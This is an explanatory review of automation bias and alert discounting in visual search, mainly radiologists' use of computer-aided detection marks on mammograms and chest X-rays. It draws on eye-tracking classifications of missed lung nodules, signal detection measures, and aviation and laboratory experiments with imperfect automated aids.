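# Automation bias and the discounting of automated alerts in visual search

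## How automated aids work in visual search, and how people go wrong with them

Visual search means looking through an image or a scene to decide whether a target is there, and where. Radiologists look for tumours on X-rays, and airport screeners look for explosives in baggage. Both often use an aid, which is software that analyses the same image and advises them. Hospitals call the older versions computer-aided detection, or CAD. The advice is usually an alert, a signal that a target may be present. An alert at a particular place on the image is called a mark.

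People make two opposite errors with these aids. They miss targets the software left unmarked, and they dismiss correct marks. Missed targets often result from automation bias, the habit of relying on an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. Dismissing correct marks can result from discounting, which means giving an alert less weight than its accuracy warrants, or even ignoring it.

Suppose a radiologist is reading a routine screening mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, that shows a small cancer near the chest wall. The automated aid has missed the cancer and marked only some harmless specks of calcium a few centimetres away. The radiologist inspects the mark, judges the specks harmless and clears the case, so she misses the cancer too. Nobody can tell from the case record alone how she missed it. If her eyes never came near the chest wall, she made what eye-tracking researchers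 call a search error. If her gaze paused briefly on the cancer but nothing struck her as unusual, she made a recognition error. If she studied the spot for some time and concluded that it was normal tissue, she made a decision error. Researchers distinguish these errors mainly by dwell time, the total time the eyes spend on a region.

If an aid had circled the cancer, it would probably have helped a radiologist who had never looked there, but it would have done less for one who had already studied the spot and rejected it. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of circles around harmless specks may also glance at a correct one and move on.

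### Four combinations of target and alert

A target is either present or absent, and the aid either gives an alert or does not. In each of the four resulting situations, the person can answer "target present" or "target absent".

| Situation | Person answers "target present" | Person answers "target absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Target present, alert | Correct; counts towards compliance | Miss despite a correct alert; possible discounting |
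| Target present, no alert | Correct; the person found what the aid missed | Omission error; counts towards reliance |
| Target absent, alert | Commission error; counts towards compliance | Correct; the person overruled a false alert |
| Target absent, no alert | The person's own false alarm | Correct; counts towards reliance |

An omission error is missing a target that the aid failed to signal, like the cancer near the chest wall. A commission error is following an alert or suggestion that is wrong. The radiologist would have made one if she had called the woman back for further tests because of the calcium specks.

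The example also shows that the table can be hard to use, because the entries depend on what researchers count. The aid gave a false alert for the specks and no alert for the cancer, so a researcher who counts places on the image would enter this mammogram in two rows. A researcher who counts whole cases would enter it once, as a case with a target and an alert. A radiologist who recalled the woman because of the specks would then score a hit for the wrong reason.

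Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguished compliance from reliance as two forms of response to a warning system. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, define each as a proportion across many cases. Compliance is the share of alerts to which the person responds "target present", and reliance is the share of cases without an alert to which the person responds "target absent". Both proportions count the aid's correct and incorrect outputs alike, so a high value is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, someone with 100% compliance follows every false alert as well as every true one.

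To establish that a radiologist discounts alerts, a researcher has to know how accurate the alerts are and show that she gives them less weight than their accuracy warrants. One dismissed mark is not enough evidence. If only a few marks in a hundred fall on a cancer, a sensible radiologist will dismiss most of them and occasionally dismiss a correct one. Establishing an omission error also requires a comparison with unaided reading, because the radiologist might have missed the same cancer without the software.

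### Sensitivity, specificity, d′ and criterion

Suppose a radiologist reads 200 mammograms in a laboratory, 100 with a cancer and 100 without. She reports 84 of the cancers, and she also reports a cancer in 16 of the healthy cases. Her sensitivity, the share of targets that she reports, is 84%. Her specificity, the share of target-free cases that she correctly clears, is also 84%. In a second session, with a similar set of images, she reports only 69 of the cancers but raises only 7 false alarms. In a clinic, 15 more women with cancer would have been wrongly cleared. But because her false alarms also fell, the drop in sensitivity doesn't by itself show that she saw less well.

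Signal detection theory separates the two things that may have changed. It assumes that every case gives the radiologist some amount of evidence for cancer, and that these amounts spread out in a bell curve, with the curve for cancers lying higher on the scale than the curve for healthy cases. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (read "d-prime"). It expresses how well she separates targets from non-targets. Her criterion, c, is the amount of evidence she demands before she reports a cancer, measured from the midpoint between the curves. With H for the share of targets she reports and F for the share of healthy cases in which she raises a false alarm:

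d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the first session, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1, which gives a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. In the second, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.07) about −1.5, so d′ is still 2 but the criterion has risen to 0.5. She told cancers from healthy tissue as well as before but required more evidence before reporting a cancer. If she had found 69 cancers and still raised 16 false alarms, d′ would have dropped to about 1.5, meaning she had become worse at telling them apart. She finds 69 cancers in both cases, so that number alone cannot distinguish them.

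An aid can shift a criterion, as can the expectation that targets are rare. If the radiologist demands more evidence where the software has marked nothing, she will make omission errors on visible cancers that she has looked at. If she demands less evidence inside a circle drawn by the software, she will find more of the marked cancers but also make more commission errors.

A lower d′ does not show which stage of the search failed. If a radiologist's eyes skip a corner of the image, she reports fewer cancers while her false alarms may stay the same, so d′ falls even though she recognises cancers as well as ever when she looks at them.

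*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment that uses these measures. Thirty-two students kept a moving ball on target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and they reported a failure whenever the gauge left its safe range. Failures occurred on 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students with imperfect aids knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

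Students with the false-alarm-prone aid followed 93% of its true alerts and 35% of its false ones. Those with the miss-prone aid accepted its silence on only 5% of the failures it missed, so they made almost no omission errors. Sensitivity (d′) was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid, so the false-alarm-prone aid left students worse at the task than no aid. Criterion did not differ significantly between the groups.

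False alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance, while misses appeared to affect only reliance. Students whose aid gave many false alarms tracked the ball worse even before any alert had sounded, presumably because they were watching the gauge. Each group had only eight students, and the gauge was always in the same place, so nobody had to search for anything. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat compliance and reliance as independent.

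### Where the idea of automation bias came from

Pilots in early studies of cockpit automation fared less well than the students, who knew their aid was prone to misses. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues confronted pilots with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, one quarter made the same mistake.

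In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the standard definition of automation bias. It covers omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. They studied pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which electronic screens replace most of the dials.

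People who monitor instruments for a long time might miss events even without an automated aid. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students kept a symbol aligned with a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

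The aid failed to flag six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups saw the same events on the same displays, so general inattention cannot explain the gap. For six other events, the aid gave instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did. Even so, the aided group responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.67 versus 83.68), because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong.

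It is less certain how far these results apply to mammograms. A student who checked the gauge had the answer, but a radiologist who checks the tissue near the chest wall sees a grey shape that may or may not be a cancer, and an experienced colleague might read it differently. Jovchevski and colleagues count following an aid's bad advice as automation bias only if evidence against the aid was available. Otherwise, it is an ordinary mistake. In visual search, that evidence is the image itself, which is often weak evidence.

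Researchers described the opposite failing at about the same time. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. They wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which happen when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each failing. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, and then ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Disuse includes switching a system off. Discounting is a form of disuse in which the system stays on but the person gives its alerts too little weight.

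### Complacency, trust and automation bias

Writers often use these three terms interchangeably. Complacency is a failure of monitoring in which a person checks an automated system too rarely because it seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when several tasks compete for attention, as they do in a cockpit. A radiologist reading a single image does not have to divide her attention in this way. Yet Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single tasks, including detecting cancer on radiological images, so divided attention cannot be the whole explanation.

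Parasuraman and Manzey nevertheless argued that attention plays a central part in automation bias, which is why it overlaps with complacency. Some of the best support comes from a laboratory task in which people supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something breaks, an aid proposes a diagnosis. The readings that would confirm or refute it stay hidden until the person clicks on them, so the experimenters can see who checked what. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that between 21% and 75% of participants in earlier experiments of this kind accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, and few of the participants who had opened them all made the error.

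Manzey and colleagues concluded from their experiments that people can make a commission error in three ways. They may not check the other information, they may check it and knowingly set it aside in favour of the aid, or they may look at it without taking it in, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". These closely parallel the three kinds of missed cancer. Not opening a reading resembles a search error, looking without taking it in resembles a recognition error, and setting the evidence aside resembles a decision error. However, clicks show only whether someone opened a reading. Researchers must infer what happened next, and they face the same problem when they track where a radiologist's eyes rested.

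Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people follow the aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and strong when people follow it despite being aware of that evidence. They regard the weak form as close to negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference.

Trust is an attitude towards the aid. Researchers usually measure it by asking people, and it need not match how they behave. The students in Skitka's experiment believed that their aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still relied on it enough to miss events they would otherwise have caught. Plausibly, they relied on it more to save effort than out of admiration for it, although the experiment cannot prove this. Huegli and colleagues describe the research on how stated trust relates to compliance and reliance as inconsistent, and they measure the three separately.

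Some researchers doubt that words like "complacent" explain much. Alberdi et al. (2009) accept that complacency often seems the natural explanation, but argue that the errors may instead result from complex decisions under uncertainty, in which the details of the case, the person's skill and the software's design interact. This objection is serious in radiology, because a reader who gives some weight to the absence of an alert from a good aid is using information sensibly. When the aid is wrong, though, she will look complacent to anyone who knows the answer.

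### What the aid tells the searcher, and when

*Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes aids as systems that give information on the possible presence of a target, its location, or both. A circle on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to judge what she sees there. Other aids give a judgement, such as a score for how likely it is that the woman has cancer, or a category for a lump the radiologist has already found. An aid that points should mainly affect where the reader looks. It can prevent search errors at the marked place, but may cause them elsewhere if the reader neglects the unmarked parts of the image. An aid that classifies affects the reader's decision, so it can mislead her even when she is looking straight at the target.

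Some evidence from aviation suggests that wrong advice does more harm when it recommends a response as well as identifying the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the loss was larger with the aid that recommended a response. Choosing between two ways of flying an aircraft is very different from reading an X-ray, but both can involve acting on an aid's conclusion.

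Aids also differ in when they show their marks. Some show them together with the image from the start. Others work as a second reader, and the radiologist calls up their marks only after she has searched the image unaided and formed an opinion. In principle this protects her from omission errors, because she finishes her own search before the absence of a mark can influence it. But she may search less thoroughly if she knows that the marks are coming. She could also be more likely to discount a mark that contradicts an opinion she already holds. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army, reports that people underused aids whose advice came only after they had decided. The second-reader arrangement is also useful to researchers, because they get an unaided and an aided answer from the same person on the same image and can see any change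 of mind.

A person's final answer does not show how they reached it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, note that judging people by task outcomes in drone monitoring can overlook whether they verified the aid's messages at all, so they used eye tracking to find out. To explain an error someone makes with an aid, we need to know what the person missed or ignored, whether this happened while looking, recognising or deciding, and what evidence supports that explanation over the others. For the cancer near the chest wall, one would want to know where the radiologist looked, for how long, and what she would have decided without the circle.

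## Missed lung nodules: using eye movements to sort misses by cause

The division of misses into search, recognition and decision errors comes from research on chest X-rays, where the target is usually a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer. Its shadow overlaps those of ribs and blood vessels, which can look similar. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) reports that radiologists fail to report up to 30% of small abnormalities on chest films, although they can see them once someone points them out.

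A radiologist who has missed a nodule cannot reliably say whether she looked at it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked where they thought they had looked. Their clicks were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would have looked.

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody published a way to sort misses by recorded eye movements, and researchers still use it. *RadAI* (2026), a paper on software that makes training videos for chest X-ray reading, starts from the estimate that search errors account for roughly a third of misses.

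### How the classification works

The eyes jump about four times a second, and researchers call each pause between jumps a fixation. Vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze, but a radiologist can also notice a nodule slightly to one side of it. Researchers therefore assume that she can notice nodules within a circle around each fixation, which they call the useful field of view. They measure it in degrees of visual angle, which describe how wide something appears from where the viewer sits. At 63 cm from the screen, the distance in the 1981 experiments, one degree covers about 1.1 cm of the screen.

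In one of those experiments, four radiologists each viewed ten chest images six times while wearing glasses that tracked light reflected from the eye. Six of the images contained a nodule. The radiologists pressed a key when they found one; otherwise the image disappeared after ten seconds. The equipment located their gaze to within about one degree, and the nodules were 1.3 degrees wide, so it could not always distinguish a look at a nodule from a look just beside it. This imprecision is another reason to allow some distance around each fixation.

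To classify a miss, researchers go through four steps:

1. They confirm that the image contains a nodule and that the radiologist did not report it.
2. They draw a circle around the nodule, with the radius of the useful field of view.
3. They add up the time of all fixations inside the circle. If there are none, they record a search error.
4. If there are some, they compare the total dwell time with a cut-off. Below it they record a recognition error, and above it a decision error.

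*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the limits in the original work as 2.8 degrees and 600 milliseconds. Later studies often use a cut-off of one second. With the original limits, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. The radiologist had therefore looked at the nodule or very close to it in about 70% of the misses.

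Suppose three radiologists miss the same faint nodule beside a rib. Radiologist A looks down the middle of the lung, and her gaze never comes within four degrees of the nodule. Radiologist B looks at the nodule briefly and moves on. Radiologist C looks at the nodule, then at a rib on the other side of the chest, then at the nodule again before clearing the image. The table gives invented dwell times for all three and shows how researchers would classify each miss, first with the original limits and then with a wider circle and a later cut-off.

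| Radiologist | Dwell within 2.8° | Dwell within 5° | Class with 2.8° and 600 ms | Class with 5° and 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 ms | 300 ms | Search error | Recognition error |
| B | 450 ms | 700 ms | Recognition error | Recognition error |
| C | 800 ms | 900 ms | Decision error | Recognition error |

The same eye movements lead to three different explanations for the three misses under the original limits, but only one under the other limits. Real results would normally change less, because these dwell times are unusually close to the limits. Still, a report that "30% were search errors" means little unless it also states the circle and the cut-off.

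### How far to trust the classes

Researchers do not agree on the size of the circle. Wu and Wolfe cite an estimate by Kundel's group that a radius of 3.5 degrees works best for finding nodules, and an experiment with 300-millisecond exposures in which detection fell by half when the nodule was five degrees from the centre of gaze. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies and give a radius of five degrees as the maximum for chest X-rays. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* describes five degrees as the usual diameter, which gives a circle with a quarter of the area, and uses 2.5 degrees for its own study of CT scans. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices through the body, and nobody knows exactly how the added depth changes what a person can take in at once.

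Wu and Wolfe conclude that readers should be cautious about any figure for how much of an image someone examined. They are more confident in comparisons, such as the finding that people looked at more of an image in one condition than in another, because both measurements use the same circle.

A second difficulty is that people can judge a place without looking straight at it. If radiologists detect some nodules five degrees from the centre of gaze, they can presumably also notice a shadow there and dismiss it as a blood vessel. Radiologist A may have done this. If so, researchers using the original limits would say that she never searched that part of the lung, when she had searched it and misjudged what she saw. Experts also learn which places they can skip. Wu and Wolfe compare this to looking for a pepper grinder in one's own kitchen without checking the floor.

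Radiologists seem to find very few nodules with peripheral vision, at least in CT scans. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported a study in which 990 of 992 correctly detected nodules lay within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked. However, this figure covers only the nodules that the radiologists found, so it doesn't show how many places they rejected using peripheral vision alone.

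Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) warn in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that a single dwell cut-off may misclassify misses, because some nodules are much harder to recognise than others. In another of the 1981 experiments, three experienced readers fixed their eyes on a cross and then saw a chest image for between 60 and 480 milliseconds, with the possible nodule exactly where they were looking. Their detection rate rose with exposure time up to 180 milliseconds, then levelled off at about 84%. At the longest exposure, they detected all of the most visible nodules but only 53% of the least visible ones.

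Carmody and colleagues argued that to judge the harder cases, readers had to compare the spot with normal structures elsewhere in the chest. When radiologists could move their eyes freely, they often looked at a nodule, looked at least five degrees away and then returned. They did this for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence and 86% of those they looked at but did not report. Such returns made up only 1.7% of eye movements on images without nodules, but this figure is not directly comparable because it is a percentage of eye movements rather than of nodules.

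A return of this kind is better evidence of a decision than dwell time alone, because it suggests that the radiologist suspected something and checked it. Radiologist C made such a return, so there is a good case for calling her miss a decision error whatever dwell-time cut-off is used.

Without such a pattern, a long dwell shows only that the radiologist kept looking at that place. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) reports earlier work by the same group, in which radiologists spent an average of 2.76 seconds on tumours they found, 2.44 seconds on tumours they missed and 0.51 seconds on tumour-free areas. Krupinski and colleagues thought that the radiologists who missed tumours had failed to recognise the features they were looking at as parts of a tumour. They did not infer that the radiologists had considered a tumour and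 ruled it out.

Another report in Diagnostic Imaging, on a comparison of radiologists and medical students searching for lung nodules, supports this reading. The researchers concluded that radiologists, unlike students, show unconscious detection, meaning that their eyes stay longer on nodules than on healthy tissue even when they are not aware of having found anything. "Decision error" is therefore a misleading name if it suggests the radiologist always made a conscious choice. An aid's marks can also lengthen dwell, as three radiologists showed in *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), so a dwell cut-off based on unaided reading may not suit images with marks.

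The share of misses in each class also varies between studies. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, tracked the eye movements of four radiologists reading 45 chest images with 33 nodules. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, and in 65% of cases for more than one second. By this measure, none of the misses were search errors. One likely reason for the difference is that these radiologists had up to 40 minutes for a set of 40 images, whereas those in the 1981 experiment had ten seconds per image.

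The proportions of search, recognition and decision errors also vary with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on three-dimensional scans, describes a lung CT study that found relatively few decision errors. In a simulated flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and hardly any were search errors. In three-dimensional breast X-rays, readers missed specks of calcium through search and recognition errors about equally, but missed masses mainly through recognition errors. The proportions from 1978 therefore cannot be used to explain why radiologists miss cancers with a particular aid.

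### Looking without seeing

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave the best-known demonstration that radiologists can look at something and not notice it. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty did not report the gorilla, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that 12 of these had looked directly at it.

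Wu and Wolfe report that the radiologists' eyes rested on the gorilla for 329 milliseconds on average, and they regard most of the misses as recognition errors. A decision error is very unlikely, because a radiologist who studied the gorilla would not conclude that it was normal tissue. The eight radiologists who did not look directly at it may have missed it for another reason.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something unexpected while busy with another task. The radiologists were looking for nodules and had no reason to expect a gorilla, so missing it is different from missing a nodule. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* also cautions that other things can keep radiologists from noticing a finding. For example, they are more likely to miss an abnormality after finding another one in the same image. So the experiment shows that radiologists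 can fixate on something without noticing it, but it does not measure how many nodules they miss this way.

Something similar happens when people check an automated aid. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 engineering students the space-capsule task that Manzey and colleagues also used, and had the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the end. The program stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis. The researchers then asked the students which readings they had clicked open and what those readings had shown.

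Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened everything, including the readings that contradicted the aid, but four of them apparently had not taken in what they saw. The remaining student seems to have known about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

If the researchers had counted only clicks, they would probably have concluded that all five had knowingly trusted the aid over the evidence. The answers to the questions afterwards suggest a different explanation for most of them. But the numbers are very small, and a student who understood a reading and then forgot it would look the same as one who never took it in.

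### What the searcher's answers can add

Researchers can rule out some explanations for a miss without an eye tracker, for example by showing a radiologist the same case twice. If she misses a nodule the first time and finds it the second, she can evidently recognise it, and the first miss was partly due to chance. If she misses it both times, a momentary lapse becomes less likely.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, turned this idea into a calculation. Call the miss rate in the first round P1, the miss rate in the second round P2, and the share of targets missed in both rounds P12. If all misses are due to chance, P12 should equal P1 × P2. If the same targets always defeat the searcher, P12 should equal the smaller of P1 and P2. For results in between, the share of targets that she will miss every time is:

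repeatable share = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 images with nodules twice and misses 20 each time. She would miss about 4 nodules twice if chance alone were responsible, and all 20 twice if she always missed the same ones. If she misses 12 twice, the repeatable share, meaning the nodules she would miss every time, is (0.12 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.4 + 0.12), or about 11%. She has a 10% chance of missing each of the others on any reading.

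Li and colleagues had people search for a T among Ls. With white letters on a plain grey background, nearly all misses were due to chance. When the letters varied in contrast and the background resembled mammogram texture, people made both chance misses and repeatable ones, and the repeatable misses were more common for faint letters. A second look by the same person should therefore help more with clear targets than with faint ones.

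Repeating a search does not show the stage at which it failed. Li and colleagues point out that someone who habitually ignores the lower left corner would also miss the same targets twice. That would be a search error, but someone who always mistakes a particular nodule for a blood vessel would miss it twice too. The method also depends on the viewer not remembering the images.

Asking people to point to the target excludes hits made for the wrong reason, such as the recall for calcium specks. Manning and colleagues counted a nodule as found only if the radiologist's mark fell within its radius. They acknowledge that this strict rule may have raised their 27% miss rate, presumably because a slightly misplaced mark counted as a miss.

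Confidence ratings help to distinguish misses caused by caution from those caused by an inability to tell nodules from healthy tissue. If a radiologist clears an image but rates the nodule's location as somewhat suspicious, she noticed something there and would have reported it under a lower criterion. If she rates missed nodules as no more suspicious than healthy tissue, caution cannot explain the misses. Her confidence is a less reliable guide to whether she is right. Kok, Niehorster and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*, cite a study in which medical students were right on only 69% of the X-ray diagnoses they rated "definitely correct".

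Response times can show whether people gave up early. If a radiologist spends as long on the images where she misses a nodule as on comparable images that she correctly clears, haste probably doesn't explain the misses. But a long response time does not prove a thorough search. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, describe an earlier experiment that penalised people for answering too quickly. Participants took longer but were no more accurate, possibly because they had already decided and were waiting to answer.

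The most direct test is to point to a place and ask whether it contains a target, which removes the need to search. Krupinski and colleagues tried this with five trainee radiologists, using tumours chosen for being hard to see. They measured performance as the probability that a trainee would rate an image with a tumour as more suspicious than one without, so 0.5 means guessing. After 15 seconds of free search, the trainees scored 0.50. When two lines showed them where to look before the image appeared for a fifth of a second, they scored 0.61. With a circle on the image as well, they scored 0.77.

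The lines helped, which shows that part of the trainees' problem was not knowing where to look. But they still did poorly when they were looking at the right place, so search errors could not explain all of their difficulty. The circle helped further, which complicates the method, since the way a researcher points to a place changes how well people judge it. Researchers also need to ask about healthy places, as this experiment did, because otherwise people can score well by answering "yes" whenever somebody points.

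### Showing searchers where they looked

If radiologists cannot remember where they looked, showing them might help. Krupinski and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which their group tested this with chest X-rays. After a radiologist searched an image, a computer circled every place where her eyes had rested for more than one second, and she looked again. Overall detection scores rose by 16%. Compared with a second look without circles, radiologists reported 20% more of the true tumours and made 27% fewer false reports, so they had not merely become more willing to report tumours.

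In a follow-up, the researchers ignored the gaze recordings and circled places that were likely to contain a tumour, and performance rose by 21%. Radiologists seem to have benefited from having a place singled out, without needing to know that they had looked at it before. Long dwell is still one way to choose where to put the circles when nobody knows where the tumours are.

Other researchers have shown people which areas they had and had not searched, but this has mostly failed to improve their searches. In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, Drew and Williams (2017) ran six experiments with 109 people, who searched for a faint shape in outdoor scenes or artificial textures. Accuracy improved in only one experiment, where, before confirming their answer, people saw the ten areas they had looked at the least. The target lay in one of those areas on only about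 8% of the trials that had a target, and people did no better on those trials than on the rest. A repeat of the experiment with more frequent targets found no benefit. Drew and Williams concluded that the one positive result was probably a fluke.

Peltier and Becker tested 369 people and got mixed results. In their first experiment, people searched a greyed-out "Where's Waldo?" picture, and each section became clear when they looked at it. They searched longer and more accurately than people who saw the normal picture. In the second, each section turned grey after people looked at it. They were less accurate than the comparison group, and when Waldo was absent they gave up after 19 seconds instead of 30. A third version, which uncovered the sections automatically, also reduced accuracy. Two comparisons with simple letters showed no effect.

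Peltier and Becker suspected that the grey covering discouraged people from going back to places they had not examined properly. People returned to a section much less often when it turned grey, and they may have already looked at the section containing Waldo without seeing him. Kundel's group had a related problem when they made radiologists view chest films in six separate pieces to improve coverage. The radiologists did not find more nodules, but they made 37% more false reports, probably because they could no longer compare a suspicious spot with the rest of the chest.

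Kok and colleagues compared two kinds of gaze feedback in 78 medical students who were learning to find lung nodules. One group saw which areas they had looked at, another saw where their eyes had lingered, and a third got no gaze feedback. On a later test without feedback, neither kind improved the students' performance or their ability to judge how well they had done. Students who looked at more of the image did not find more nodules.

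## Letters hidden in noise: how marks narrow the search

Marks on an X-ray may keep a radiologist from looking at the unmarked places. This is hard to measure with real images, because the cancers a commercial aid misses may also be the ones people find hardest to see. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) avoided this problem in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* by using letters and a simulated aid. People looked for a T among Ls on a cloudy background textured like a mammogram, and the researchers controlled how often the aid was right.

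The 47 participants had no training in radiology. *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* (Ridley, 2012), a trade-press report on the study, describes the procedure. Half of the displays contained one T. Participants clicked on the T or, if they did not find one, on an "absent" button, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. About half of the participants searched without an aid. The others searched the same displays with marks on 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls, and they knew that the aid would sometimes miss the T or mark an L.

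In one of the two experiments, heavy noise made the letters hard to find, but anyone who found the T could easily tell it from an L. In the other, the noise was lighter and the letters stood out, but the Ts and Ls looked more alike. The marks in the hard-to-find experiment mainly showed people where a T might be. In the hard-to-identify experiment, they mainly served as a hint about whether a letter people could already see was a T. Each condition had only about a dozen people, so the experiments could miss effects of moderate size.

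### A better average that hides a loss

In the hard-to-find experiment, people without the aid found 81% of the Ts. People with the aid found 97% of the marked Ts but only 56% of the unmarked ones. Since the aid marked three quarters of the Ts, the overall share they found was:

0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 56% ≈ 87%

The aid therefore seems to have helped if we look only at the total. The table shows what happens to 100 Ts, assuming the marked and unmarked ones were equally hard to find.

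| Targets | Found without the aid | Found with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 75 that the aid marks | 61 | 73 |
| 25 that the aid leaves unmarked | 20 | 14 |
| All 100 | 81 | 87 |

The aid adds 12 targets and loses 6. The 6 lost targets are omission errors in the strict sense, because people without the aid found such targets on the same displays.

Ridley reports that the aid significantly improved people's sensitivity in this experiment, but Drew told Ridley that the benefit for marked targets and the harm for unmarked ones roughly cancelled out. The counts in the table do not support this, because marked targets were three times as common as unmarked ones. For any single target, though, the possible loss was larger than the possible gain. A mark raised the chance of finding it from 81% to 97%, while the lack of a mark lowered the chance from 81% to 56%.

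Whether an aid helps or hurts overall depends on how many targets it marks. If people always found 97% of marked targets and 56% of unmarked ones, an aid would have to mark about 61% of targets for them to find as many as they did alone. People may search differently with an aid that marks fewer targets, though, and a later experiment tested this.

### Where people looked

The gaze recordings help explain the loss. People with the aid looked at marked Ts after about 530 milliseconds, compared with 1,918 milliseconds for unmarked Ts. They were also more likely to never fixate an unmarked T, so at least some of the additional misses were search errors. And they spent less time looking at the empty space between letters. This is probably a mistake in heavy noise, because a person who does not know where the letters are has to search the background to find the faint ones.

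Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe also measured coverage, the share of the display that a person has looked at. People with the aid covered less in both experiments. To measure coverage, researchers draw a circle around every fixation and add up the area inside the circles, counting overlapping parts once. Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), for example, used circles 2.1 degrees across in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*.

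Coverage depends heavily on the size of the circle drawn around each fixation to represent the useful field of view. Suppose one person's fixations form a regular grid spaced four degrees apart, and another person's form a grid spaced five degrees apart. If each circle has a radius of one degree, the first person has covered about 20% of the display and the second about 13%. If the radius is 3.6 degrees, the circles overlap and both have covered all of it. Something similar may have happened in the hard-to-find experiment, where the difference in coverage vanished when the researchers assumed a larger useful field.

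A small circle is probably the better choice for faint letters. In a later eye-tracking study with a very similar task, Li and colleagues point out that looking two degrees away from a T might be close enough if the T has high contrast but not if it has low contrast. The fall from 81% to 56%, however, does not depend on circle size. The coverage figures alone would be weak evidence that marks narrow the search, but together with the missed targets they are fairly convincing.

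### Did people run out of time?

People with the aid searched for about as long as people without it. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe therefore suggested that people spend a roughly fixed amount of time on a display, so time spent inspecting the marks leaves less for the other letters and the background. On this account, people can miss an unmarked target even if they don't trust the aid very much, because they stop searching at the usual time.

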